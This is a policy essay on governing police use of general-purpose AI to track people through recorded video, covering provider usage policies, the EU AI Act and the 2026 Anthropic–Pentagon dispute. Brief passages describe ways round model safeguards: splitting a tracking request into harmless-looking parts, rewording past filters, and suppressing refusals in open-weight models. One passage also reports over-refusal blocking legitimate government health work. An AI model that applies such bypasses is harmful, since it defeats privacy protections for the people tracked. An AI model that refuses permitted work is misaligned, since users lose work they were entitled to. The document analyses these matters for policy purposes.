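A judge can require approval for each case whatever software the officer uses. But approval to look for the thief may not limit how far the search can go, and an AI agent decides many of the steps itself. If it finds nothing on the station's cameras, it may move on to the bus company's and then the town's. The approval therefore needs to specify which cameras and hours the agent can search. The police force can enforce those limits by giving the agent access only to those recordings. This works in all three set-ups because the recordings are stored in a video management system that can block access to them.

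This kind of approval works poorly for pattern searches. A request to find everyone who visited three shops in three days does not identify a suspect, so the judge would have to decide whether the pattern itself justifies investigating the people who match it.

Audit logs may improve in a police product. An officer can type "inv" as the reason for a search, but has to describe the person accurately for the software to look for the right one. An auditor can therefore learn more from the request than from the stated reason, although the request still doesn't show why the officer wants to find that person.

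When an officer uses general-purpose AI over the internet, part of the log belongs to the provider, and if the officer uses a private account, the force may have no record. When the AI runs on the force's own machines, the only log is the one the force sets up, and an officer with administrator rights may be able to delete it. The video management system can still record who exported which recordings.

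An agent also produces far more material to audit. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, OpenAI argues that small teams with paper-era methods can't review systems that work at machine speed, and proposes using AI for the reviews. OpenAI sells AI and so stands to gain from this proposal, but its point about volume is sound. An auditor would need to see the candidates the agent rejected as well as its answer, because the agent examined the movements of those people too, though they weren't the target.

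### A function with no switch

The French regulator CNIL preferred a version of BriefCam without face recognition, and the company had announced one in December 2023 that left the function out of both the interface and the algorithms. A developer can remove face recognition this way when separate components compare faces and clothes. A general-purpose model compares two pictures of a man in a red jacket with the same network it uses to read a chart or describe a photograph, so nobody can remove the ability to match people and leave the rest intact.

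CNIL's procedure for investigative software also relies on each program having a known set of functions. In 2011, CNIL noted that the police would submit a technical file giving the exact functions of each program. Nobody could list every function of a general-purpose model.

A vendor can instead filter requests, as Flock does for race and religion, but an officer can often find the same people by using other words. Withholding the tools that tracking depends on is more effective. GPT-4o failed most of the witness benchmark's time tasks without a travel-time check, and a product that lacked both this check and the search across cameras would be much worse at tracking. Withholding these tools would achieve little if the force ran the model on its own machines, because a travel-time check takes a few lines of code and the model can write them.

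A regulator could also test the finished product on footage of volunteers, wording requests in many different ways to see how often the system linked sightings of the same person. A product meant to be unable to track people would fail if any wording worked reliably. The testers would need a right of access. Stanley and Yu report that Flock has kept the security research company IPVM from testing its products, which Flock can do because it controls them through the cloud.

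### A search that nobody had to buy

A council that votes on surveillance purchases can examine a police product before the force signs the contract, but it may never see a general-purpose model that the vendor adds later in an update. BriefCam's face recognition reached French police through an update.

In the other two set-ups, there may be nothing to vote on. A city may already pay for a chatbot so that staff can draft letters, and an officer can upload video to the same account. An open-weight model is free to download, and a computer bought for other work may be able to run it. A rule covering new uses of existing technology, like the New Zealand police's policy, would apply in both cases, but it depends on an officer realising that uploading a few clips is a new use.

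### What the providers forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict surveillance, but in different words. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect in its present form on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter.

| Provider | Operative words | Effect on the search for the laptop thief |
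|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tracking of a person without consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data" | Barred, unless a government contract changes the terms |
| OpenAI | No "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", and no law enforcement use "without our review and approval" | Allowed only if OpenAI approves |
| Google | No content that tracks or "monitors people without their consent" | Barred, unless Google makes an exception |

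Anthropic's wording fits recorded video best. It covers movements as well as biometrics, so it applies even when someone is searched for by their jacket, and it lists monitoring in law enforcement investigations as an example of a forbidden use. It also bars customers from using Claude to build or improve surveillance tools, which would rule out a police product for this kind of search. Anthropic's separate rules for agents forbid tracking people's movements without notice or consent. Read literally, the policy even bars a search for a lost child, who can't consent. However, Anthropic can agree to different terms with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate.

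OpenAI's ban on biometric identification covers only live searches, so the approval requirement matters more for recordings. In its principles for national security partnerships, which also cover law enforcement, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". A search that the law authorises and limits would fall outside that part of the definition, so the protection it offers depends largely on how strict the law is.

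Google can make exceptions to its policy "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". The policy doesn't specify who decides this, and a police force could argue that almost any investigation qualifies.

These policies restrain the police only if the provider can tell what the police are doing, and a film editor checking whether an actor wears the same jacket in every scene might send a model much the same request as the laptop officer. There is some evidence that the policies deter official customers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a report by the news site Semafor that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's terms.

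The terms can also depend on how a customer gets access to the model. OpenAI prohibited military use in 2023, but the Pentagon had access to its models through Microsoft's cloud service, which wasn't subject to the same policies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. But Microsoft barred American police from using the same service for face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Anthropic's policy now expressly covers people who use Claude through cloud companies, resellers or other firms' products.

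Licences for open-weight models often don't restrict use. Even if a licence does restrict it, the developer can't see how police use the model on their own computers and can't cut off access by closing an account.

### When a model says no

Providers also train their models to refuse some requests. In 2023 OpenAI held back face recognition in ChatGPT, partly because some places require consent to use biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. That autumn OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, the version of GPT-4 that could read images refused more than 98 per cent of requests to identify people. No independent figures seem to be available for today's leading models.

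Even a perfect score on such a test would be weak evidence about tracking, because the laptop officer asks which pictures show the same man, not what his name is. In the witness benchmark, models from OpenAI and Anthropic usually picked out the right person, which they could hardly have done if they routinely refused. They might refuse more often when given real footage of people who hadn't consented, but an officer can split the job into harmless-looking parts, such as sorting pictures by jacket colour.

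Refusals also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

Refusals offer almost no protection when the force runs the model on its own machines. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues largely stopped 13 open-weight chat models from refusing harmful requests by suppressing a single pattern in each model's internal activity.

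### Duties on model makers and on police in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats makers of general-purpose models separately from the companies and public bodies that use them. Since August 2025, makers have had to document their models and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose systemic risks. Their makers must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Makers of smaller open-weight models are exempt from most of the documentation. None of these duties requires makers to approve or check individual police searches.

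The rules on biometric searches apply to whoever supplies the finished system and to the police who use it. Under Article 25, a police force that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the duties a vendor would normally have. A force that builds its own search system around a downloaded model is in much the same position.

The system must then keep a log of when each search began and ended, which database it used, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement. These duties depend on what the system is used for, so they apply in all three set-ups. But they don't start until December 2027, and they don't cover a search by clothing alone, because it isn't biometric.

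Article 25 also requires a provider to help a new provider that turns its system into a high-risk one, by giving it information and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out that change. A police force that ignored such a ban would have to meet the act's requirements without that help, which may be impossible for a model it can reach only over the internet.

### "All lawful uses"

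The main test of a supplier's limits on use came from the American military. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic had relaxed its terms to allow the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

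The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitoring couldn't block anything.

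In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

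The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. Anthropic's clause might still have restricted the department, because the two sides could mean different things by "mass surveillance". Suppose an agency buys location data or video from a private company and asks a model to trace everyone who attended a rally. If no law clearly forbids this, a contract for all lawful uses allows it, but a ban on mass surveillance might forbid it.

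On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause, or the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating the same company as essential to national security.

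Amodei refused. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, and the department designated it a risk under two laws.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused the first of the two laws. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable AI model. Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

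The government told the appeals court in Washington that this ruling didn't affect the second designation because the two were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The court upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

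On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree. The court does not seem to have decided by early December, so one designation is unlawful while the other stands.

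Neither court had to decide whether the ban on mass surveillance was a good idea, and neither ruling binds the government to such a ban. Lin stressed that the department may choose any AI supplier. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would therefore protect suppliers from being punished for refusing, but it wouldn't prevent the surveillance if another supplier agreed to support it.

### What OpenAI agreed

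OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, so the department had another supplier immediately. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the work without running into the same problem.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract, which lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had rejected. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After protests from users and employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March the company announced stronger terms. The new terms prohibit the department from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking and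 the use of personal data bought from companies.

The ban would nominally stop a military analyst from tracking an American across recorded video from different cameras. But it begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and EFF objects that the government interprets that phrase in its own way. The word "intentionally" could also allow searches that capture Americans while looking for someone else.

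OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law wouldn't loosen the contract's limits. In the passages OpenAI published, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon doesn't cover military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement. An OpenAI researcher said it also excludes intelligence work under Title 50, the part of American law that generally governs covert operations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). These exclusions matter because intelligence agencies are the most likely to want mass surveillance.

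The main advantage of OpenAI's arrangement over Anthropic's earlier one is technical. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, the company operates its own safety software there, and staff with security clearance help oversee the work. The company says this lets it verify independently that the department respects the limits. If it works as described, OpenAI can detect a forbidden search, which Anthropic couldn't do with Claude Gov. No outsider has published a check of this, and OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that it may have a limited view of highly sensitive work. The company could end the contract over a breach, but Anthropic's experience would give any supplier reason to hesitate.

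### Who should set the limits?

The argument for leaving the decision to elected government is that voters can remove a government but not a company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the conservative America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking on critical work while keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the software will do. OpenAI also says in its principles that accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI.

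This is a good reason for a legislature to decide, but a weaker reason to accept a contract clause written by the department that wants to use the software. In this dispute, Congress didn't debate or vote on the line between lawful surveillance and mass surveillance. In France, the police used BriefCam for eight years without following rules that elected officials had already made.

Those who want suppliers to refuse some uses can answer that the law is slow and that developers know best where their models fail. Anthropic told the department that its limits came from how the models behave, not from second-guessing military operations. That reasoning is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, since a model that tracks people accurately may be more dangerous to their privacy than one that makes mistakes. The refusal also didn't deprive the department of AI for even a day. But it started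 a public argument, and the ban on tracking Americans with purchased data appeared in OpenAI's contract only after that argument began. A supplier's refusal can therefore be useful while no law exists, but the next supplier can agree to the same use, and new management at the first can reverse the refusal.

The third view is that limits belong on the data and its use. If a law lets the officer in the laptop case search only the station's cameras for half an hour without approval, the same limit applies whether the officer uses Flock's software, a chatbot or a downloaded model. The supplier also doesn't have to judge each investigation. But somebody has to pass such a law and check that the police obey it. Checking is harder when a police force runs its own model on its own copy of the recordings than when its searches pass through a vendor.
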